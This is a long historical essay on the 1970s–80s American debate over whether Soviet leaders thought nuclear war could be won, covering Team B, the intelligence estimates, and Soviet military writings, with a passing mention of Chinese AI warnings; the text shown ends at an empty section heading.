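# Did Soviet Leaders Believe Nuclear War Could Be Won? The Cold War Dispute, the Later Evidence, and Its Use in Judging Beijing on AI

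## The question and why it mattered

From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, officials, intelligence analysts and scholars in the United States argued over whether Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. They could not rely on Soviet leaders to answer truthfully, so they studied Soviet military books, counts of missiles and shelters, and Party leaders' speeches. They often drew opposite conclusions from the same material.

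In December 1976 Team B, a panel of outside experts whom the CIA had brought in to challenge the official estimates, wrote in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* that the Soviet leadership "seems to have concluded that nuclear war could be fought and won". But Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Communist Party from 1964 to 1982, declared several times that such a war would be "unwinnable" and "madness", as Time recalled after his death. Today it is similarly unclear how far the Chinese leadership's public warnings of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence match what it believes.

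### The terms of the argument

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it would gain. Because this depends on how the attacker estimates its losses, Soviet leaders' beliefs about nuclear war mattered a great deal to Americans. A threat that would deter a government that thought nuclear war ruinous might not deter one that expected to survive it.

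Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which each side can destroy the other's society even after being struck first. Many American strategists of the 1960s and 1970s saw MAD as a fact and wanted to preserve it. They thought each side should stay vulnerable by not building strong defences or weapons that could disarm the other. A government that rejects this advice may adopt a war-fighting posture, which consists of forces and plans meant to limit damage and gain a military result if nuclear war comes. Such a posture relies on counterforce, the targeting of enemy weapons, above all missile silos, instead of cities and industry. A nuclear war is winnable if one side can emerge from it as a functioning state, better placed than its enemy, even if tens of millions of its own people die.

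People constantly confused first strike, preemption and launch on warning, which all describe when a country fires its missiles. Suppose Soviet and American troops face each other in a crisis over Berlin. It would be a first strike if the Soviet leaders had no reason to expect an American attack but fired at American silos anyway, hoping to destroy the missiles before anyone could use them. It would be preemption if they fired because they believed the Americans were about to launch, for example after intelligence officers reported that American crews were loading bombers and that Washington meant to attack at dawn. It would be launch on warning if they waited until their radars detected American missiles in flight, perhaps twenty minutes from impact, and fired before the missiles landed.

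The cases differ in how much the leaders know. Misreading the enemy's plans is enough to cause a preemptive strike, whereas launch on warning goes wrong only if the sensors, or the people reading them, report an attack that is not happening. The side being attacked cannot tell a preemptive strike from a first strike. Both also require much the same accurate missiles, since both target silos that are still full, so an analyst could not infer the intention from the number of missiles.

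Distinguishing preemption from preventive war reduces the apparent conflict between Team B and Brezhnev. The panel wrote that Soviet leaders felt they had to be ready to strike first if war "appears imminent", which is preemption. Brezhnev, according to The Press' *'No limited N-war'* (1981), said that Soviet doctrine precluded a "first strike" and preventive wars. A leader could hold both positions at once. In 1982 Brezhnev went further, pledging to the United Nations that his country would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. If he meant it, the pledge ruled out nuclear preemption too.

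### The two sides of Soviet doctrine

In American usage, a military doctrine is roughly a service's guide to fighting. The Army, Navy and Air Force each write their own, and the government has no approved state doctrine above them. The Soviet term, *voyennaya doktrina*, was much broader. CIA analysts defined it in *The Soviet General Staff* (1986) as the official state view of the nature of war, the likely opponents, the structure and use of the armed forces, and the preparation of the country. They thought "national security policy" would often be a better translation.

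Soviet military doctrine had a political side, which covered whether and why the country would fight, and a military-technical side, which covered how. The political side rested on Marxist-Leninist theory and changed slowly, while the technical side changed whenever new weapons appeared. In *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1988), William F. Scott, a former American air attaché in Moscow, wrote that, by the Soviet account, the Party formulated the political side, the armed forces had primary responsibility for the technical side, and Party leaders made the final decisions.

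The CIA analysts gave more weight to the General Staff, the central planning body of the armed forces. In their account, the Politburo (the Party's ruling committee), the Defence Council and the collegium of the Ministry of Defence approved doctrine in peacetime. But the General Staff ran the process of revision and controlled the information that reached those bodies, and so made sure that whatever they approved agreed with its own views. The two accounts are largely compatible, since one concerns formal authority and the other concerns control of the drafting. Neither account establishes whether a Politburo member who approved a doctrine would follow it in a crisis. Benjamin Lambeth of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the American military, argued in *How to Think About Soviet Military Doctrine* (1978) that doctrine gave military planners a useful way of ordering their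 ideas but did not bind the political leadership.

This division let people quote Soviet doctrine in support of opposite claims. Scott recounted that a 1971 handbook for Soviet officers called the country's doctrine "offensive in character", while official texts from 1981 on called it defensive. In 1987 a book for officers explained that only the political side was defensive. A government could therefore promise never to start a war, train its army to attack once one had begun, and see no contradiction.

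American hawks and doves each relied on a different side of Soviet doctrine. According to The Christian Science Monitor's 1980 survey of the dispute, *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View*, hawks took the military manuals as genuine and the politicians' talk of mutual suicide as camouflage. Doves took the politicians as the higher authority and discounted the manuals, since military writers could hardly tell soldiers that the war they were training for was unwinnable. More data would probably not have settled the dispute, which Lambeth concluded in *The State of Western Research on Soviet Military Strategy and Policy* (1984) came mostly from conflicting prior assumptions about the Soviet Union and only partly from ambiguity in the evidence.

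### Three questions run together

The question of whether Moscow believed it could win a nuclear war combined three separate questions. The first was whether Soviet leaders expected to survive such a war and win it. The second was whether they built forces to fight a nuclear war or only to deter one. The third was whether their beliefs would lead them to take greater risks.

In a single paragraph, Team B made three claims that each need their own evidence. The panel inferred from the scale of Soviet programmes that the leaders wanted superiority, said that they might feel a war-winning capability was within their grasp, and added that even a lesser advantage would leave them "less deterred than we" from using nuclear weapons first.

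Preparing to fight a nuclear war does not by itself show that a government expects to win one. A government might think nuclear war unlikely but possible, and expect a hundred million dead without shelters and accurate missiles and sixty million with them. It would have good reason to build both, even though it had no reason to call sixty million dead a victory. It may also build them to deter, on the theory that an enemy will take a capable opponent more seriously than a suicidal one. Fritz Ermarth, one of the experts who had briefed Team B, described something close to this in *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* (1978), where striving to survive and defeat the main enemy if deterrence fails itself helps prevent the war.

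American practice supports the same conclusion. The Christian Science Monitor's survey noted that the United States had long targeted Soviet silos and command bunkers far more extensively than it admitted. *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, a ten-year retrospective on the panel, recalls that Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's secretary of defence, was asked about emerging victorious from a nuclear war. He replied that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail deserved impeachment. Weinberger was describing a duty of office, which a person can accept while expecting the war to be a catastrophe.

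The intelligence agencies split on this point, though they were all looking at the same forces. They issued their agreed judgements as National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), and Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator and diplomat, traces the one of December 1976 in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. In the main text, the drafters held that the Soviets were striving for war-fighting and war-survival capabilities that would leave them better placed than the United States if war came, but did not say whether Moscow thought this realistic. The State Department's analysts dissented, denying that Soviet leaders regarded a war-winning or war-survival posture as a practical objective. The military services also dissented, holding that the leaders thought the goal attainable.

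A government's belief about whether it could win a nuclear war also does not determine how it will act. An estimate issued in February 1960 assumed, for the sake of argument, that the Soviets had come to believe they could win a general war with acceptable losses, but judged that Moscow would probably still prefer to press its advantage by political and psychological means. A government can also gamble without any hope of winning a nuclear war. Garthoff observes that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 arose from Soviet strategic weakness. Lambeth expected strong pressures toward caution in a confrontation between the superpowers. His *Risk and Uncertainty in Soviet Deliberations About War* (1981) found that the leaders' worries about the shortcomings of their own forces made the more ominous parts of Soviet doctrine somewhat less alarming.

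The worry about Soviet risk-taking did not depend on Soviet leaders believing they could win a nuclear war, though. In a 1974 dissent, the American military services argued that Moscow foresaw a decisive shift in the strategic balance, and that superiority would let it act more freely abroad. This required Soviet leaders to believe only that Washington would back down first, so evidence that they dreaded nuclear war would not refute the services' argument.

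### From 1956 to 1985

The dispute makes more sense against the dates.

- 1956: Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader after Stalin, announced that war between capitalism and communism was no longer inevitable. One reason he gave was that the communist side now had "formidable means" of rebuffing an attacker, by which, on Scott's reading, he meant the small Soviet nuclear stockpile.
- 1959: Soviet leaders concluded that nuclear missiles would decide any future war, and set up the Strategic Rocket Forces.
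- 1962: Khrushchev placed nuclear missiles in Cuba and withdrew them under American pressure.
- 1969: The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began. At the first business meeting the Soviet delegation called war between the two countries "disastrous for both sides". In the same year the Soviet Union passed the United States in the number of intercontinental missiles.
- 1972: Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I in Moscow. It capped the number of missile launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, and an accompanying treaty restricted defences against missiles.
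- 1976: Team B delivered its report.
- 1977: Brezhnev explicitly denied, for the first time, that his country sought military superiority.
- 1979: Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December, and Carter soon asked the Senate to put off a vote on the treaty.
- 1982: Brezhnev made his pledge to the United Nations.
- 1985: Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared together in Geneva that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

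American Air Force intelligence had claimed since the late 1950s that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, but according to Garthoff, the issue stayed mostly in the footnotes of the intelligence estimates through the 1960s. The Soviet Union was well behind the United States at the time. The argument flared up when parity, or rough equality in strategic forces, made the claim worth debating again.

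Judgments of parity depended on whether people counted launchers or warheads. The Soviet Union passed the United States in total missiles and bombers in 1973, but the Americans had by then begun to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. In 1980 they still had about 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet 6,000, so people who counted warheads saw the Soviet Union as catching up rather than pulling ahead.

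### What hung on the answer in Washington

The dispute mattered most immediately for SALT II. Team B held that Soviet leaders saw détente (the relaxation of tension in the 1970s) and SALT as ways "more effectively to compete with the United States". If that was right, a treaty would lull Americans into restraint while Moscow kept seeking an advantage. If Soviet leaders had instead accepted that neither side could gain from a nuclear war, equal ceilings served their interests too, and they had reason to comply.

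New missiles raised a similar problem. Advocates of the MX, a large American missile able to destroy Soviet silos, warned of a "window of vulnerability," a period in which accurate Soviet missiles might destroy most American missiles in their silos. The danger depended on how willing Soviet leaders were to attempt such a strike, knowing that American submarines would survive. People who thought Soviet leaders mainly feared attack saw the MX as harmful, because threatening Soviet silos would give Moscow a stronger motive to strike first in a crisis.

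American targeting policy changed while the argument was still going on. Lambeth had already written in *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat* (1975) that the declared Soviet doctrine of massive preemption, and the prospect that Moscow might one day carry it out with devastating effect, were a major factor in the revision of American plans. Until August 1980 the United States said that it deterred attack mainly by threatening Soviet cities. The White House then moved the declared policy toward graduated strikes on military targets. The change makes sense if Soviet leaders expected their state to outlive its cities, because deterring them would then require threatening the missiles, bunkers and forces on which that expectation rested. It also brought American declarations closer to the Soviet manuals that had caused the alarm, so a Soviet analyst who reasoned as Team B did could have concluded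 that Washington now believed nuclear war could be won.

American estimators habitually leaned toward the worst plausible reading in such cases. Garthoff reports their reasoning that an underestimate could bring disaster and defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. He objects that they treated Soviet intentions as fixed. Soviet programmes were at least partly a response to American ones, so an overestimate that led Washington to build more weapons could help produce the threat it described.

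## The 1976 Team B reassessment

Garthoff thought that American estimators had been too ready to assume the worst, but the people who brought about Team B believed that the CIA had underrated the Soviet threat for more than a decade. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, compared old American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers with what the Soviet Union later built, and argued that the forecasts had usually been too low. His argument had some merit. In 1964 the estimators had written that they did not believe Moscow aimed to match the United States in intercontinental missiles and bombers, but five years later the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Forecasters can undercount missiles for many reasons, however, so the low forecasts did not show that the estimators had misread what the missiles were for, which is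 what Team B set out to prove.

### From Colby to Bush

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent private citizens who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work for the White House, shared Wohlstetter's worry. Its members included Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, and George Shultz, later Reagan's secretary of state. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the board's chairman, George Anderson, proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Gerald Ford in August 1975. Outsiders would examine the agencies' secret evidence to see whether it supported a different conclusion.

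William Colby, then director of central intelligence, put the board off without flatly refusing. With the unanimous support of the agencies' chiefs, he suggested that the board examine an estimate then in preparation before deciding what to do. He also defended his analysts. Colby (1975), in *Briefing Notes Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid 1980s*, told the board that he was sending a copy of his letter to Ford's national security adviser because otherwise the president might get a "very erroneous impression" of the 1974 and 1975 estimates. The board found the new estimate weak and proposed the experiment again in April 1976. George Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, consented, and by June he and the board had agreed on the rules.

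Team B consisted of three panels of outsiders. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another Soviet defences against low-flying bombers, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, Soviet strategic objectives. The name "Team B" now mainly refers to Pipes's panel. All three panels had access to the data that the intelligence agencies' own analysts used. The agencies, as "Team A", continued working on the yearly estimate of Soviet strategic forces, which they had begun before the panels existed.

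### A "lawyer's brief" in twelve weeks

The panel's members wrote in their report, which the CIA has since released, that their sponsors had deliberately picked analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the intelligence agencies did. Besides Pipes, the members were William Van Cleave, a professor; Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's intelligence agency; John Vogt, a retired Air Force general; and Thomas Wolfe, a Soviet specialist at RAND. Their advisers included Paul Nitze, who had worked on American nuclear policy since the Truman years, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

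Team B's members were to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the agencies thought. This differs from finding the most likely explanation, since a good case can be made for a conclusion that is probably false. At their first meeting, on 18 August 1976, they agreed that their product would be a "lawyer's brief", according to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). A week later Pipes told them that if the data allowed another reading of the threat, they should argue for it as strongly as possible. Yet in the introduction to the finished report they claimed to have made "every endeavor to look objectively" at the evidence and to offer a non-partisan evaluation. Someone who read only the report would not have known that it was written to argue one side.

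The members had also reached some of their conclusions early, so they were testing an opinion they already held. At that first meeting they agreed that the estimates rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The library of documents Pipes had ordered for them was not due until the following Monday. This looks worse than it was, since several of them had worked with such estimates for years, and Senator Malcolm Wallop later denied that Pipes had written about Soviet intentions before looking at the data.

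Team B had twelve weeks, and some members had less. Most worked part-time, several for only a day or two a week. The original timetable gave Pipes one week in September to write the first draft. In their report, the members conceded that the time "clearly was insufficient" and that the product had suffered.

### The argument

The panel began with how the agencies gathered information. Most of what they knew came from satellite photographs and intercepted signals, which analysts called "hard" data. Analysts could count silos in a photograph, but they could not tell from it why the Soviet government had built them. For motives, they relied on "soft" evidence such as military books, speeches to Party audiences, and reports from agents and emigrants. All of it could be read in several ways, and some may have been planted. The panel complained that analysts had written more about each Soviet missile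 than about why the country wanted so many.

The panel next argued that analysts cannot interpret a count of missiles without some idea of what the owner wants. If they do not work this out deliberately, they will assume an answer without noticing, usually that the owner wants what they would want. This is mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary reasons as one's own side would, and the panel called it perhaps the gravest single cause of error in the estimates. It argued that Americans thought nuclear war suicidal and disliked military spending, so the drafters supposed that Soviet leaders also thought nuclear war suicidal and would cut spending once they had caught up.

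Some of Team B's examples were good. In 1969 the drafters separated Soviet forces able to reach America from those aimed at Europe and Asia, and explained that the Pentagon sorted its own forces the same way. But the Soviet military kept some intercontinental missiles pointed at Europe and China, and planned to use all its nuclear forces together. The drafters had also written for years that the cost of weapons was holding the Soviet programme back. Then a source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported a total twice the American estimate. The panel was right that the Soviet economy had restrained the leaders less than the drafters thought. But the agencies had counted the missiles by other means, so the new figure meant mostly that the same forces had cost more, and it did not show what those forces were for.

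The panel replaced the American assumptions with an account of Soviet thinking. It argued that Soviet strategists followed Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who held that war continues politics by other means, and saw no reason why nuclear weapons should change that. They judged their position by the "correlation of forces", which included economic strength, political cohesion and morale as well as weapons. They were cautious when the correlation was against them, and their doctrine obliged them to press forward when it favoured them. The panel agreed that Soviet leaders had usually backed away from confrontations with the United States, but attributed this to weakness and concluded that a stronger Soviet Union would behave more boldly.

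According to the panel, Nikita Khrushchev had allowed a real debate in the early 1960s over whether nuclear weapons made war suicidal. The traditional side won after the mid-1960s, and it became official doctrine that a nuclear war "could be waged and won". Victory meant Soviet political and military control of the postwar world. The panel took the military programmes since then, including those for shelters and buried command posts, as proof that Soviet leaders believed the doctrine.

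The report's central claim varies in strength. On one page the panel faulted the agencies for ignoring "the possibility" that the Russians believed they could fight and win a nuclear war if deterrence failed. A few pages later it wrote that the leadership "seems to have concluded" that such a war was winnable. Later still it stated outright that the Russians "regard nuclear war as feasible" and were working to be able to win one. The first version is a fair criticism of the estimates. The other two are claims about what a few Politburo members believed, and the panel supported them mainly with evidence about Soviet doctrine and weapons.

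The panel saw a possible threat "cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983", as well as a longer-term one, and complained that the agencies had not examined the timing. It also thought Soviet leaders might expect to gain enough superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

The minutes show more disagreement on the panel than its report does. On 8 September Graham said that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. Vogt thought that they would rather avoid war, and had built strong forces to make Washington hesitate to use nuclear weapons while the Soviet army exploited its superiority in Europe. The two generals had the same evidence and neither was complacent, but they disagreed about the purpose of the missiles. Graham drafted the report's paper on civil defence, which describes deterrence as "a derivative function" of preparing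 to fight and does not mention Vogt's objection.

### The submarines nobody could find

The panel's treatment of anti-submarine warfare shows how it handled missing evidence. American missile submarines, hidden in the open ocean, would survive an attack on the silos and were the main obstacle to any Soviet victory. In every estimate since 1971, the agencies had judged that Soviet forces would not be able to find enough of them. In 1975 the drafters wrote that the Soviets had "little potential" for success in the next ten years.

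The panel reasoned that finding the submarines must be among Moscow's highest priorities. It said that Soviet scientists had been working on the problem since the late 1950s, with particular effort since the mid-1960s on methods that did not depend on sound, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic field or the disturbance in its wake. Spending on this research had grown for ten years. Yet nobody had seen a working system in service, which the panel found "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might "have, in fact, deployed some operational non-acoustic systems". It then argued that predicting ten years of failure was illogical when Americans understood the programmes so poorly.

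A simpler explanation was that the research had not worked. The sea is large, and a submerged submarine disturbs it very little. The panel's example of a breakthrough was an American device that had doubled the range of magnetic detection to a mile or more, which is of little use for searching an ocean.

An example with odds shows the error. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the Soviets have a working system in service, and that American intelligence would miss such a system half the time. If there is no system, intelligence will see nothing. An analyst who sees nothing should therefore halve the odds to 1 to 8, or about 11 percent. If the Soviets hid the system so well that Americans would miss it nine times in ten, the chance would fall only to about 18 percent. However secretive the Soviets were, failing to see a system could never make its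 existence more likely. Their heavy spending justified a higher starting estimate, but the panel had already counted it.

The panel had a stronger case when it said that the agencies had been too confident. The drafters admitted that they knew little about Soviet basic research, which made a ten-year forecast of failure hard to justify. But the panel overstated this point too. It wrote that the chance of Soviet success was "not zero, as the current NIE implies", but the drafters had written "little potential", which does not mean zero.

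Other parts of the report raise the same problem. The panel held that Communist leaders could not mislead their own officials without causing confusion, so what they told internal audiences was sincere. If they told Westerners something different in private, the panel thought they were presumably trying to influence foreign opinion. Under this rule, Brezhnev could not have persuaded the panel that he thought nuclear war unwinnable by telling an American so. A Soviet leadership that dreaded nuclear war would also have signed arms treaties and acted cautiously in crises, but the panel regarded treaties as a way of holding America back and attributed caution to weakness.

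The thesis could still have been weakened by evidence that Soviet leaders had told their own officials victory was impossible, cut the military budget, or grown stronger without taking greater risks. Americans could hope to observe the last two within a few years, but they did not have the access to Soviet deliberations needed to detect the first.

The members could also drop a suspicion. In September Van Cleave presented a paper on whether Soviet submarines might fire missiles on a low, flat path that would shorten American warning time. Graham cautioned against driving intelligence "to prove the negative", and said that the agencies could reasonably expect to detect tests. Wolfowitz suggested that the Soviets liked to conceal important capabilities, and Jasper Welch, an Air Force general advising the panel, replied that they had little to gain by concealing this one. None of the ten papers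 in the final report is on the subject. In the paper on the Backfire, a bomber whose range the agencies were disputing, the panel also gave the evidence that the Soviets meant it for Europe and China, including the lack of a large tanker fleet, and then argued that it could also be used against America. If the panel had treated submarine detection as it treated the missile question, it would have had to say that nobody had found a working system.

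### What the agencies and the Senate made of it

The Intelligence Community Staff, which worked for the director of central intelligence, compared the report with the estimates issued since 1960. In a surviving draft of 14 February 1977, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), the reviewers wrote that Team B's alternative view was "asserted, not documented". But they agreed that the agencies had been guilty of mirror-imaging and had made too little effort to understand Soviet motives. They also supported the panel's account of the 1960s. They concluded, after re-examining soft data the agencies had at the time, that Soviet strategists had toyed with assured destruction under Khrushchev and dropped it in the middle of the decade. Estimators who had studied that material and noticed that the Soviet rocket forces grew out of the artillery would have been readier to expect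 the Soviets to seek superiority rather than parity.

The reviewers rejected other charges. The estimators had differed from Team B on submarine detection "on the basis of analysis", not because they assumed Soviet scientists thought like American ones. The reviewers also did not find that the estimators had bent their judgements to suit American arms-control policy. The low missile forecasts of the late 1960s had come from factors such as the age of the missiles then in service and the research analysts could observe. The estimates' customers were also partly responsible for the neglect of Soviet aims, since the State Department and the White House's national security staff had shown little interest in the agencies' views on the subject.

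An intelligence official who received the draft answered four days later in a memo also titled *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). He wrote that he would have signed the Team B report, though he conceded that it was less well documented than he would have liked and blamed the shortage of time. He was hardly independent, since he had written most of the Air Force dissents that the panel cited with approval. But he sensibly proposed that a group including outside scholars spend longer on the question and separate what Americans knew, what they thought, and what they could only guess.

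In its February 1978 report, the Senate committee reviewed the procedure and did not judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. It approved of having outsiders challenge the estimates and found that the two technical panels had worked well, with real give-and-take. It found little give-and-take in the panel on Soviet objectives. The committee concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" that panel's outcome, and that the panel had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates when it was supposed to produce alternatives to parts of the new one. It also found that the agencies had made matters worse by sending relatively junior analysts to debate well-known and articulate opponents.

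Senator Gary Hart, in a separate statement, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that people who want to know why an institution keeps erring should ask its critics. He suggested that a similar experiment in 1962 would have called for people who had doubted the "missile gap", the nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles that had alarmed Americans around 1960. This is a good defence of one-sided panels, provided the other side answers at equal length. In 1976 the other side's case was in a committee document, and the senators thought its discussion of Soviet objectives "too brief to be useful".

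Wallop objected that the committee could not judge the quality of an estimate while refusing to ask whether it was accurate. He was right in principle, but nobody in Washington in 1978 could check what the Politburo believed. Moynihan proposed judging each side by how well it predicted events. That test would favor whoever had correctly forecast the number of Soviet missiles, but a correct forecast would not show why Moscow built them.

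### What changed in the estimates

The agencies' language had been hardening for years before Team B existed. Team B itself collected the passages below, which run up to 1975. It chose ones that made the older estimates look complacent, so if anything they understate how worried the drafters already were.

| Estimate | What the drafters held about Soviet aims |
|---|---|
| 1964 | They did not believe that Moscow "aims at matching the United States" in intercontinental missiles and bombers. |
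| 1968 | It was "highly unlikely" that Moscow would seek enough superiority to bring significant political gain. |
| 1970 | Acknowledged parity was "an important Soviet objective". |
| 1973 | The Soviet effort went beyond "merely trying to keep up with the competition". |
| 1975 (NIE 11-3/8-75) | Soviet programmes "raise the elusive question" of whether the leaders wanted some form of superiority. |
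| December 1976 (NIE 11-3/8-76) | Moscow was striving for war-fighting and war-survival capabilities that would leave it better placed than the United States. |
| January 1977 (NIE 11-4-77) | Soviet leaders had not accepted mutual assured destruction as a doctrine, but recognised mutual deterrence as a present reality that would be hard to change. |

The estimates changed in substance between 1975 and 1976, because the drafters turned a question about Soviet aims into a statement. The timing makes some influence from Team B likely. The CIA's *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* dates the panel's report to 1 December 1976 and the estimate to 21 December. In his covering memo, Bush wrote that the participants had reached their judgements after hearing alternative views from within the agencies and from panels, but he did not say what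 difference the panels had made.

The Senate committee rejected a press report that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees". The Intelligence Community Staff found no reasonable cause for the change except "constant reappraisal of the evidence at hand". The staff had an interest in saying so, since admitting that outsiders had rewritten the estimate in an autumn would have been embarrassing. But the older estimates support this explanation. Each step in the table before 1976 followed new Soviet missiles, and by 1975 the drafters had already noted that Soviet forces had gone well beyond the minimum needed for deterrence. Team B probably hastened the next step and sharpened its wording, but the agencies were already moving in that direction.

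The agencies also stopped short of Team B's main conclusion. Wallop complained that the 1976 estimate mentioned Soviet thinking about winning wars but still measured both sides' forces by the standards of mutual assured destruction. The estimate of January 1977 directly addressed the question that Team B had accused the agencies of avoiding. According to a summary of the CIA document, they agreed that Soviet military doctrine called for the ability to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. They did not agree that Soviet leaders expected to succeed, and they could not agree on how confident Moscow had become. Bush explained in his covering note that the estimate therefore presented two general lines of argument without making each agency commit to one. Policymakers could at least see that the experts were divided, which the confident language of earlier estimates had tended to hide.

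Team B's clearest effect was on procedure. It had complained that the drafters slipped in "net assessments", judgements about how Soviet forces would fare against American ones, without doing the analysis. By early February 1977 the director of central intelligence had promised the advisory board that future estimates would label such judgements and give their basis. Team B did not get the permanent role it had asked for, in which a new panel of outsiders would report perhaps every second year and no agency could revise the reports. Jimmy Carter abolished the advisory board soon after taking office.

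### From the leak to Carter's targeting directive

Details of the exercise leaked to newspapers several times while it was under way, and the New York Times published the fullest account on 26 December 1976, less than a month before Carter's inauguration. Bush and the board's chairman had both forbidden any disclosure. The Senate committee never learned who was responsible for the leaks. On 2 December, after an official had refused to declassify their report, Pipes and his colleagues discussed how to reach a wider audience. Pipes suggested articles that avoided secret material, while Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would discredit the panel. The minutes do not show that any of them talked to the press. Pipes followed his own suggestion in 1977 with an article in Commentary magazine, which argued that the Soviet Union thought it could fight and win a nuclear war.

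The Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that warned of a Soviet drive for dominance and later campaigned against SALT II, announced its formation in November 1976, before Team B had finished its report. Nitze and Pipes were among its founders. The committee did not grow out of the report; the same people were making the same case through both, though only the committee could make it openly. Reagan joined the committee and later gave many of its members posts in his administration.

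Pipes credited Team B's ideas with leading to PD-59, the 1980 presidential directive that lay behind the shift toward graduated strikes on military targets. In an interview for WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, he said that the Carter administration had at first rejected Team B's findings. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, then appointed his own panel, which Pipes said reached "very similar conclusions within a couple of years" and gave Carter the basis for issuing the directive.

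Other evidence supports part of this. By early 1978, more than two years before the directive, Carter's secretary of defence, Harold Brown, had written in his annual report that Americans could not assume that "pure deterrence" explained the Soviet buildup. Moynihan quoted the passage in his statement to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He thought that in a year official Washington had gone from treating Team B's view as heresy to treating it as respectable. But Brown also said he was puzzled as to "why the Soviets are pushing so hard", which suggests that he had not accepted Team B's explanation.

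Pipes's account also starts too late. In 1975, a year before Team B met, Lambeth named Soviet doctrine as a major reason for revising American war plans. Brown said at the Naval War College in August 1980 that the new policy was no radical departure from that of the past decade. The belief that Soviet leaders took nuclear war-fighting seriously helped shape PD-59, but American planners held it before Pipes's panel began work. They also did not need the panel's stronger claim, since the possibility that Soviet leaders expected to survive a nuclear war was reason enough to change the targets.

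## What Soviet military writings said

The officials who reviewed Team B's report complained that the panel had asserted its view of Soviet thinking without documenting it. Pipes supplied quotations in Commentary in July 1977, arguing that Soviet officers' writings showed that their government thought it could win a nuclear war. In 1978 Raymond Garthoff replied that officers writing in a journal closed to foreigners had accepted mutual deterrence. Both men could quote Soviet officers accurately because the officers wrote for different readers and disagreed with one another.

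### A book, a journal and an encyclopaedia

*Military Strategy* was the Soviet book that Western analysts knew best. The Defence Ministry's publishing house brought it out in 1962 and revised it in 1963 and 1968. A group of officers wrote it under Marshal Vasilii Sokolovskii, who had been chief of the General Staff until 1960. Censors cleared it for open sale, so the officers knew that foreigners would read it. *Soviet Military Strategy* (1962), as the book is titled in English, called wars between states with different social systems "particularly decisive" because the officers saw them as a higher form of class struggle.

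Sokolovskii's group expected a war with the West to become an all-out nuclear war at once or very soon. *Current Developments in Soviet Military Doctrine* (1985), a draft conference talk that the CIA has released, describes the group's view that nuclear weapons of every range would hit every target of military value, armies would rush to exploit the damage, and the homeland would survive as well as its defences allowed. By 1985 a deputy chief of the General Staff had written that many of the central propositions in the group's book were obsolete.

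The book also includes a long chapter on American and NATO strategy before it turns to Soviet strategy. Western readers searched such chapters for Soviet views too. In *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War*, Mary FitzGerald (1986) noted that Soviet writers often used "U.S. doctrine" as a foil for present and planned Soviet doctrine. This helped analysts but also left them much room for interpretation, since they had to decide which statements about American doctrine actually described Soviet doctrine.

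*Military Thought* was the General Staff's journal. Officers wrote it for other officers, on subjects such as surprise attack, the movement of air-defence forces and ways of calculating the balance of nuclear forces. Soviet civilians and foreigners could not buy it. The military also issued secret and top-secret versions, and the CIA obtained and translated many of the articles. *Collection of translated Soviet military journal articles from CIA's archive* (Kivimäki, 2017) lists them with the classification of each.

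The restriction gave authors less reason to write for foreign readers, but they still had editors and superiors to satisfy. *Military Thought* is therefore better evidence than Sokolovskii's book of what officers told one another, though not obviously of what the Politburo thought.

Soviet officers disagreed in print about the role of conventional forces, the length of a future war and the effects of the first nuclear attack, but they agreed that a general war would probably begin with a surprise attack. The CIA (1962) described Soviet military thought as "in a dilemma" because military leaders encouraged debate to improve doctrine, then lamented that opinion was seriously divided.

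The most senior author was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984. He wrote the 1979 article on military strategy in the *Soviet Military Encyclopaedia*, an open reference work for officers and educated readers. Ogarkov wrote that a world war would be a decisive clash between the socialist and capitalist systems. He thought the two sides might fight with conventional weapons alone for a time, but that the war could grow into a general nuclear one. By Soviet definition, strategy ranked below doctrine. Scott wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the provisions of doctrine had the force of law and that strategy carried them out.

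It is uncertain how closely the Party controlled what marshals published. FitzGerald noted that Ogarkov wrote in 1979 that his country would not use nuclear weapons first, three years before Brezhnev made that pledge to the United Nations. She inferred from this that the Politburo did not necessarily censor prominent officers. But Ogarkov may have had permission, and Khrushchev had made the same promise in Pravda in 1963. The episode shows only that a marshal did not have to wait for a leader's speech to copy.

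### Pipes's argument

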